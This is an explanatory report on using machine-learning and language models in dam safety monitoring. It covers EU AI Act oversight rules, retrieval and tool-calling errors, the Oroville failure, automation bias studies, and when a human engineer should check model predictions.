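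The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, defines a safety component as one that either has a safety function, meaning it is meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or would endanger them if it failed. The amendment excludes AI used solely for purposes such as convenience or performance optimisation, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Software that shares load between turbines to save water might therefore be excluded at one plant but included at another, where an overloaded turbine could injure staff.

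The European Commission published draft guidelines on the high-risk category in May 2026. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, notes that a system is high-risk under the draft only if the organisation using it has also been designated by its government as a critical entity under a separate EU directive. The same monitoring software could therefore be high-risk at a large power company and unregulated at a small private dam, regardless of the danger to people downstream.

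The examples on the Commission's page *Critical Infrastructure* do not include a dam. The table matches likely uses at a dam to the nearest examples, so its last column is an inference.

| Use at a dam | Nearest example from the Commission | Probable status |
|---|---|---|
| Moving spillway gates | Linking water-level data to the management of locks: high-risk | High-risk |
| Warning that the dam may be failing | Detecting heavy objects on weak bridges: high-risk. Warning a control centre of a power outage: not high-risk | Uncertain |
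| Predicting turbine maintenance | Predicting maintenance on a gas pipeline with independent safety systems: not high-risk | Not high-risk, if independent protection remains |
| Forecasting electricity demand | The same use on a power grid: not high-risk | Not high-risk |

Behaviour models fall in the uncertain row. The Commission counts the bridge system as high-risk because the system's failure could leave a possible collapse undetected. It excludes the outage warning because an operator decides what to do and the warning is one of several precautions, not essential to safe operation. Its examples for electricity grids are hard to reconcile because it counts anomaly detection as high-risk when it supports decisions about grid stability, but not when it gives a human operator something to check.

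By this reasoning, a model that runs alongside fixed thresholds and regular inspections is probably not high-risk. If the owner removed the older alarms and relied on the model, it might become high-risk even though the software hadn't changed, because a missed alarm would be far more dangerous.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) states that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The draft predates the July amendment. A final version is expected by the end of 2026, according to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), an article by the software vendor Secure Privacy.

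### Human oversight and the delayed deadlines

Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, remain aware of automation bias, and override the output or stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The July amendment changed several neighbouring articles but not Article 14.

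For automatic spillway gates, these duties could mean showing the operator the forecast and the measured water level side by side, and providing a manual control that works when the software fails. Article 14 does not require the overseer to be a licensed engineer or to approve each gate movement. An owner could therefore comply even if nobody checked a particular prediction against a reading.

The duties for critical infrastructure were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that the amendment moved the date to 2 December 2027. The deadline for AI built into certain regulated products is in 2028. A gate controller might fall into that group as part of a machine, but the amendment also changed the EU's machinery rules, so its maker would need legal advice on which duties apply.

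McCann FitzGerald add that systems in use before December 2027 will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, but public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. It is unclear whether refitting a behaviour model every year would count as a significant change. Refitting the same formula to one more year of readings probably would not, but replacing an HST model with a neural network might.

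Owners of any AI system, high-risk or not, must already take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

### How language models work with dam records

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text, which lets it answer questions and draft reports. Its training data do not include last night's pendulum reading and usually do not include the dam's private files, so developers supply this information through retrieval and tool calling.

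A retrieval system divides the dam's manuals and inspection reports into short passages and converts each one into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. When an engineer asks about the seepage limit at a weir, the system converts the question the same way, finds the closest passages and gives them to the language model with the question. The model then writes an answer, ideally citing the passages.

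Retrieval software can find the wrong passage. Suppose a 1998 manual sets the limit at 30 litres a minute, and engineers lowered it to 20 in 2015 after installing new drains. If the software retrieves only the old manual, its answer will be 30, with a citation to a real but outdated document.

In a tool-calling system, the language model produces a structured request, such as one for the residuals of three pendulums in March. Ordinary software runs the calculation and returns the results, which the language model turns into prose. The arithmetic is as reliable as that software, but the request may name the wrong pendulum or month. The prose can also omit a warning that matters more than the number, such as when a behaviour model returns "14 mm, outside the training range" and the report gives only "14 mm".

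Nogara and Bolzon suggest using language models to coordinate specialised tools and to combine readings with images, inspection reports and historical records. They also hope that these models' ability to handle unfamiliar tasks will help with extrapolation and rare events. It may help interpret unusual evidence, but if the language model calls a boosted-tree program to make a prediction at a water level above the record, the prediction will still level off.

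There is little published evidence on how well these systems work at dams. Nogara and Bolzon report that language models show promising performance in structured inspection tasks, including drafting reports automatically, but are generally less accurate than specialised models. They therefore consider language models better suited to interpretation and decision support than to detecting damage. They do not give an error rate for answering questions about a dam's records, so an owner would have to measure it, for example by asking a few hundred questions whose answers the dam's engineers already know.

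### Checking a sentence instead of a residual

Software can calculate the residual between a predicted displacement and a pendulum reading, but it can't do the same for a sentence in a report. A wrong sentence also reads as fluently as a correct one, so the reader gets no sign of uncertainty comparable to a widening prediction interval.

In the earlier pressure example, 20 pounds per square inch equals about 14 m of water and 20 kilopascals about 2 m. The monitoring database still contains the correct reading, so the residual is normal and no alarm sounds. The error exists only in the report, so somebody has to check the figure and its unit against the gauge record to find it. Owners can prevent many such errors by having ordinary software insert each figure and unit directly from the database, rather than having the language model write them.

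To check a reference, the reviewer has to open the document, confirm that the passage exists and is still current, and decide whether it supports the claim. Software can test whether a quotation appears word for word in the source, but a real quotation about a different dam, or about the same dam before a repair, would pass that test.

Spot checks often miss rare errors. Suppose a draft contains 300 factual statements, three of them wrong. An engineer who checks 30 at random has a 73% chance of finding none of the three. It is safer to check every statement that could affect a safety decision, such as those about pressures, thresholds, gate conditions and overdue repairs, and to sample the rest.

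Checking every sentence in a draft will not reveal what the draft left out. If a technician recorded cloudy seepage and the language model omitted it, every statement in the report could still be true. The client in NSPE's case noticed the missing safety features because local regulations required them. A dam engineer can look for omissions by comparing the draft with a list of required contents, such as the one in Part 12D, and with the technicians' original notes.

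## Whether the check must be made by a human engineer

Professional rules make an engineer answerable for a safety report, but it does not follow that a person is the best check on a model's prediction. The case for requiring a human check rests on five premises:

1. A false "safe" can kill people, and nobody can undo it.
2. Models err most under rare loads and in failure modes missing from their records.
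3. A model's own output does not reliably reveal these errors.
4. A qualified engineer has independent evidence that can reveal them.
5. Someone accountable must be able to act on the result.

The conclusion is that a human engineer must validate the output. This could mean that an engineer must approve the model for a stated use, or must check each prediction before anyone relies on it. The premises support the first requirement much better than the second.

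### Why a model needs an outside check

Premise 1 is true of any dam with people living below it, but not of every prediction about that dam. If a model wrongly indicates that a turbine is running efficiently, the owner loses some electricity. But a false alarm can hurt people if it leads to a sudden, unnecessary release of water. The premise therefore supports checking a prediction more strictly when an error would do more harm, but it is irrelevant to who does the checking.

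Premise 2 is slightly too strong. LSTM river forecasts level off in extreme storms, and a random forest missed 30% of the days with cracks unlike those in its training data. But in ICOLD's benchmark on a French arch dam, the median error rose only moderately when the reservoir emptied. It is safer to claim that nobody knows how large the errors will be in such conditions, because few or no readings exist to measure them, a shortage that engineers face too.

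Premise 3 holds for the prediction itself, since a prediction of 14 mm looks the same whether or not the model is extrapolating. Separate software can flag an unfamiliar load, but it cannot flag a failure mode that has not yet changed any instrument's readings.

Together, these three premises justify checking the model against evidence from outside it, but they do not require a human checker. At Taum Sauk, a program that compared the faulty level sensors with the gauge at the power station could have stopped the pumps in time. The case for an engineer depends on the other two premises, of which premise 4 is easier to dispute.

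### What engineers missed at Oroville

On 7 February 2017, water broke through the concrete chute of the main spillway at Oroville Dam in California, the tallest dam in the United States. The dam held, but both spillways eroded over the following days, and officials evacuated more than 180,000 people, according to High Country News.

The Independent Forensic Team (2018) found no single root cause of the accident. One weakness was the drainpipes under the chute, which stuck up into the concrete slab and made it thinner. The slab cracked along the pipes almost immediately after construction. When the spillway first operated in 1969, so much water came out of the drains that an early account called the flow "mystifying". Nobody took significant action, and later inspectors came to regard both the cracks and the flow as normal.

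Engineers had many chances to correct this over almost 50 years:

| Check | Why it failed |
|---|---|
| Annual and semi-annual inspections by the owner, the state regulator and FERC | Inspectors often looked at the chute only from the deck above the gates, where they could not see its steep section |
| Reviews about every five years from 1973 to 2014 | Reviewers concentrated on what had changed since the previous review |
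| Failure mode analyses in 2004, 2009 and 2014 | The first two found no spillway failure mode of concern. The third described the one that later occurred but ruled it out |
| Repairs in 1977, 1985, 1997, 2009 and 2013 | Staff treated them as routine maintenance and did not connect them with the slab's underlying weakness |
| A 2009 study of erosion below the emergency spillway | It assumed about 1 m of erodible material, although its own table recorded soil and weathered rock up to 11 m deep |

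The 2014 team ruled out the failure mode because it thought the rock would resist erosion and the reservoir would not escape. The team may have been right about the reservoir. But geologists had recorded deeply weathered rock before the dam was built, and the team does not appear to have reviewed those records carefully.

Reviewing only what has changed since the last review misses defects that were present from the start, because they never show up as changes. Refitting a behaviour model every year has the same weakness. Engineers treated Oroville's drain flows as normal, and a model trained on those flows from 1969 onwards would probably have done so too, in which case the engineers would not have corrected its error.

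More frequent inspections might not have helped. The investigators thought a closer look at the chute would have revealed only cracks and broken concrete, which inspectors did not consider serious. They called instead for periodic reviews of the original design and construction, based on complete records. A panel convened by FERC (2018) also proposed improvements to the five-year reviews. Before the investigation was complete, the California Department of Water Resources' *DSOD Inspection Reports* noted that every previous state, federal and independent inspection had found the dam and spillways safe to operate.

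Oroville shows that many qualified reviewers can miss the same defect, but not how often this happens. When a review finds a defect in time, the owner repairs it, and no one writes a detailed report like the 584-page one on Oroville.

### Seven engineers and a test embankment

A better way to measure expert judgement is to ask several engineers to predict something and then measure it. In 1976, Hynes and Vanmarcke asked seven internationally known geotechnical engineers to predict how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation failed. Each engineer also gave a range that should have had a 50% chance of containing the true height. None of the seven ranges contained it, according to Yudkowsky (2006), *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks*.

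If the ranges had been accurate and the engineers' errors independent, the chance of seven misses would have been

$$0.5^7 = \frac{1}{128} \approx 0.8\%$$

The errors were probably not independent, because engineers learn similar methods and may make the same wrong assumption about a clay. This makes seven misses less surprising, but it also makes agreement between experts weaker evidence than it looks.

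The test was probably the one described in *Undrained Deformation Behavior of Partially Consolidated Boston Blue Clay*, in which the Massachusetts Institute of Technology planned to load part of a 12 m embankment to failure in 1974. It involved a single site and a small group of engineers. The result shows overconfidence, but not that the engineers' best estimates were bad, since a 50% range is fairly narrow and can miss by a little. This fits the broader finding in *Geotechnical Engineering Reliability* (Christian, 2004) that experts estimate average trends well but underestimate uncertainty. An engineer who approves a model's prediction because it falls within a range that "feels right" may be using much too narrow a range.

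Many of the settlements that engineers later predicted for the embankments of the Ballina bypass, a road in Australia, also proved inaccurate. Kelly explains in *Insights from the Ballina bypass prediction exercise* that the builders overcame this, at a cost, with the observational method, which means measuring the ground during construction and changing the work to suit. The engineers were useful even where their forecasts had been poor, because they kept measuring and could act on what they found.

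### What an engineer can add

Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, reviewed research on expert judgements of safety risk. They conclude that giving experts' opinions extra weight is plausible only for local causes that the experts understand well. Experts might have information that others lack, or might know how a mechanism works. Both advantages are weakest where there is little relevant history and nobody understands the causes.

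This suggests asking a dam engineer questions like "Why did the uplift fall in September?", because the engineer may know that workers cleaned the drains that month and how drains relieve pressure. "How likely is this dam to fail in the next ten years?" is a much worse question. Rae and Alexander found that combining several experts' judgements can help, but they found no evidence that processing the judgements with a neural network works better than a simple combination.

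Premise 4 therefore needs rewording. A qualified engineer can obtain independent evidence by walking the dam, reading old borehole records or ordering a new measurement. But the qualification does not guarantee that the engineer will do so or will interpret the result correctly, as at Oroville, where the evidence was in the files for decades.

### Advice without authority

In the Oroville emergency, some engineers acted consistently with premise 4. With the main chute damaged, managers had to choose between sending more water down it and letting the lake rise until it flowed over the emergency spillway, a never-used weir above an unlined hillside. Dam safety engineers and geologists consulted the old records, recognised that the rock was poor and argued strongly against using the emergency spillway. Operations staff were more worried that debris and high water in the river would flood the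 power station.

At 19:05 on 10 February, managers decided to cut the release through the main spillway from about 1,840 to 1,560 cubic metres a second. They kept it at the lower rate until just before the evacuation order, about 44.5 hours later, leaving roughly 45 million cubic metres of extra water in the lake. The lake overflowed the weir, and erosion advanced quickly towards the weir. The Independent Forensic Team later found that the river was already falling when managers made the decision, so the danger to the power station was shrinking. This surprised several of the people involved.

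The managers ran inflow models almost continuously, but they used the average prediction and knowingly ignored its uncertainty. If a forecast is equally likely to be too high or too low, a release chosen to keep the predicted peak just below the weir has about a 50% chance of letting the lake overflow. People were in charge throughout, and the problem was how they used the models.

This supports the second half of premise 5, since a correct check is of little use if the person who made it cannot act on it. The word "accountable" adds a separate requirement that a person answer for the outcome, but that person need not examine every prediction. An owner's chief engineer could be accountable for choosing the model, setting its limits and deciding which warnings go to whom.

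### Automation bias

An engineer with good evidence and full authority may still accept a model's output without adequate checking. Automation bias can lead people to overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it, or to follow a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it. A wrong prediction that a dam is safe can lead to the first kind of error.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared students in a simple flight simulation with and without an automated aid that usually warned them about events. Both groups could see the same instruments. When the aid failed to warn about an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it.

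Professionals are also susceptible to automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans using suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves, and 12 of the 40 in the main test were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
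|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 45% |

Experience helped, but the most experienced group still got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. The experiment compared wrong suggestions with right ones but not with having no suggestion, so some of the errors may have come from difficult scans.

A later randomised trial dealt with that problem by giving two groups of doctors the same cases. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, recruited 44 doctors who had been trained to use AI. The group that received correct advice from a language model had an average diagnostic score of about 85%, while the group that received advice with deliberate errors in half the cases averaged about 73%. Training people to use AI is therefore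 not enough to prevent the bias.

None of these experiments involved dams. A dam engineer often has days to investigate, which should make errors easier to catch. But the experiments included many deliberate errors, while a behaviour model may be right for years before it makes its first dangerous mistake, and an engineer who has seen 5,000 correct green displays has little reason to doubt the next one.

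### The engineer who approves everything

A review is a check only if the reviewer would probably have decided differently had the model been wrong. If a qualified, accountable engineer reviews a model's output and signs the log every morning but would approve any output, the outcome is the same as with automatic approval.

Suppose a model misses 5 out of every 100 developing failures, and an engineer using independent evidence would catch 80% of those it misses. Together they miss only one. If the engineer accepts a green display without looking further 70% of the time, the number missed is

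$$5 \times (0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.2) = 3.8$$

If the engineer always accepts it, all five get through. The signature could even make matters worse, because colleagues may check less carefully if they believe someone has already checked. A rule that only requires human approval would be met in all of these cases.

### Objections to requiring a person

People are too slow for some events. At a plant with very little storage, the water can rise faster than an operator can arrive, so requiring approval for each gate movement would add danger. An engineer can still test the controls beforehand, and there is enough time for a person to check a drift that takes months to develop.

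There are also too few engineers to check everything. At two minutes each, checking a year's daily readings from 100 instruments would take about 1,200 hours. The same workload at each of India's more than 6,000 dams would occupy over 4,000 people full time. Reviewing only the alarms takes far less time, about 50 hours a year per dam if there are 99 false alarms and each takes half an hour. But a false "safe" does not produce an alarm, so engineers who look only at alarms will never review the most dangerous errors. A workable compromise is to review every alarm, a sample of ordinary readings and the long-term trends, and to keep inspecting the dam whatever the display shows.

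The most serious objection to requiring a human engineer is that independent software could do the checking. Software is not affected by fatigue and can compare every reading with a finite element model or a second sensor. It might also have detected the contradiction in Oroville's 2009 erosion study, where the table and the assumption differed by a factor of about ten.

But two programs that use the same gauge or were trained on the same record can fail together, as the level sensors at Taum Sauk did. Document-reading software can fail in a similar way. The final geological report on Oroville's spillway opened with a favourable description of the rock and left out the detailed borehole logs. A retrieval system that found only that description would have repeated the engineers' mistake and cited the report as support.

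Independent software can replace some human checks, particularly comparisons defined in advance, but it is a poor replacement for a person who notices cloudy water and decides to investigate something nobody had thought to measure.

### Weak AI or accountability

The argument for requiring a human engineer may not last if it depends on the faults of current models. The flood-forecasting tests published in 2026 found serious errors in LSTMs but smaller errors in a hybrid model. General-purpose AI is also improving quickly, so its current failures are a weak reason for a permanent rule.

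A more capable model would not solve two problems that come from missing evidence. It could not detect a weak layer in the foundation that had not affected any reading and did not appear in any document. Its owner would also find it hard to establish how often it missed real damage, because supporting even a claim of 95% detection takes 59 real cases without a miss.

The current argument for having a human engineer check a model's predictions is that engineers can make different errors from the model and can go and collect evidence it does not have. The argument cannot be that engineers make fewer errors, because they can also miss a developing failure and nobody has measured how often they do. If drones and new sensors could collect the same evidence and decide where to look next, this advantage of engineers would shrink.

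If a model had proved more reliable than human reviewers, accountability would still be a reason to make a person responsible for it, but not to have someone approve each output. Many dams have an ungated spillway, a fixed weir that releases water as soon as the reservoir is high enough. Engineers approved the design and the owner is accountable for it, but no engineer approves each release. The model could be treated similarly, with a named person responsible for its use and for withdrawing it. Requiring someone to approve each output might then lead to deaths, if reviewers overruled correct warnings.

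An accountable person will be required however good AI becomes, but whether a person must check particular predictions depends on how good AI is. For now, the evidence supports requiring a human check for slow, consequential decisions, such as dismissing a rise in seepage or continuing to fill a reservoir.

### Making the human check a real one

The simplest protection against automation bias is for the engineer to keep judging the evidence before seeing the model's output, as suggested for the model's trial year. At least some of that evidence, such as inspection notes, should not be among the model's inputs.

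The engineer also needs enough time to review the warning, but the review must end while there is still time to act. The owner should therefore set a time limit, after which the warning goes to a second person or a precaution begins automatically.

Oroville shows why an engineer's authority matters. An owner could let the duty engineer order an inspection, stop further filling or call the emergency authorities without a manager's consent, but require two people to dismiss a serious warning. This rule works when one option is clearly safer. At Oroville both spillways carried risks, so the rule would not have settled the choice, but it could have required managers to answer the engineers' objections and look again at the river level.

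Owners can find out whether reviewers are checking the model's predictions by recording each disagreement, the evidence for it and what happened later. If a reviewer never disagrees, the record is ambiguous, because the model may have been right every time. The owner can then test the reviewer by putting known errors into a training copy of the display. A reviewer who would normally catch half of these errors has only about a 0.1% chance of missing ten in a row, so ten misses would be strong evidence that the reviewer is approving predictions without checking them.

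In fast events, software can act first and an engineer can review the action afterwards. This suits actions that do little harm when the alarm is false. Stopping the pumps at Taum Sauk would have meant losing some electricity, whereas opening a large gate could drown people on the riverbank, so an automatic gate also needs a warning system for people downstream. The review should still be thorough, because repeated false stops can tempt staff to disable the protection, much as the changes at Taum Sauk did.

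### Human, model or both

There is no known direct trial of these arrangements at working dams, so the comparison has to draw on accidents, simulations and experiments from other fields.

| Arrangement | Main advantage | Main weakness | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer only | Can seek new evidence and question the original design | May accept an old defect as normal; cannot watch every reading | Oroville and other accidents, but no measured miss rate |
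| Model only | Watches every instrument and reacts in seconds | Cannot detect what its data do not reflect | Tests on apparently sound dams and simulated damage |
| Engineer reviews the model's answer | Quick, and uses both | Automation bias | Experiments in medicine and flight simulation |
| Engineer judges first, then compares | Keeps the two judgements separate | Takes more time | No known trial at dams |
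| Software acts, engineer reviews later | Fast enough for sudden events | A false action can itself do harm | Experience with conventional controls, not machine learning |

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled results from 106 experiments in various fields. On average, people and AI working together did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Combining them tended to help when people alone outperformed the AI, and to hurt when the AI alone outperformed people.

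At a dam, this suggests dividing the work between the model and the engineer. A well-tested model can predict routine displacement better than an engineer could by eye, so the engineer has little reason to adjust its prediction by a millimetre. An engineer is more likely to improve the decision when judging whether a confirmed residual, a wet patch and a blocked drain are signs of the same failure mode.

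Researchers could test this without waiting for a dam to fail. They could give experienced engineers the same set of dam records, some with simulated damage, and randomly assign each engineer to work alone, see the model's answer first, or see it only after making a judgement. They could then compare all three groups with the model alone. The trial should include inspection notes as well as instrument readings, since otherwise the engineers would have no independent evidence.
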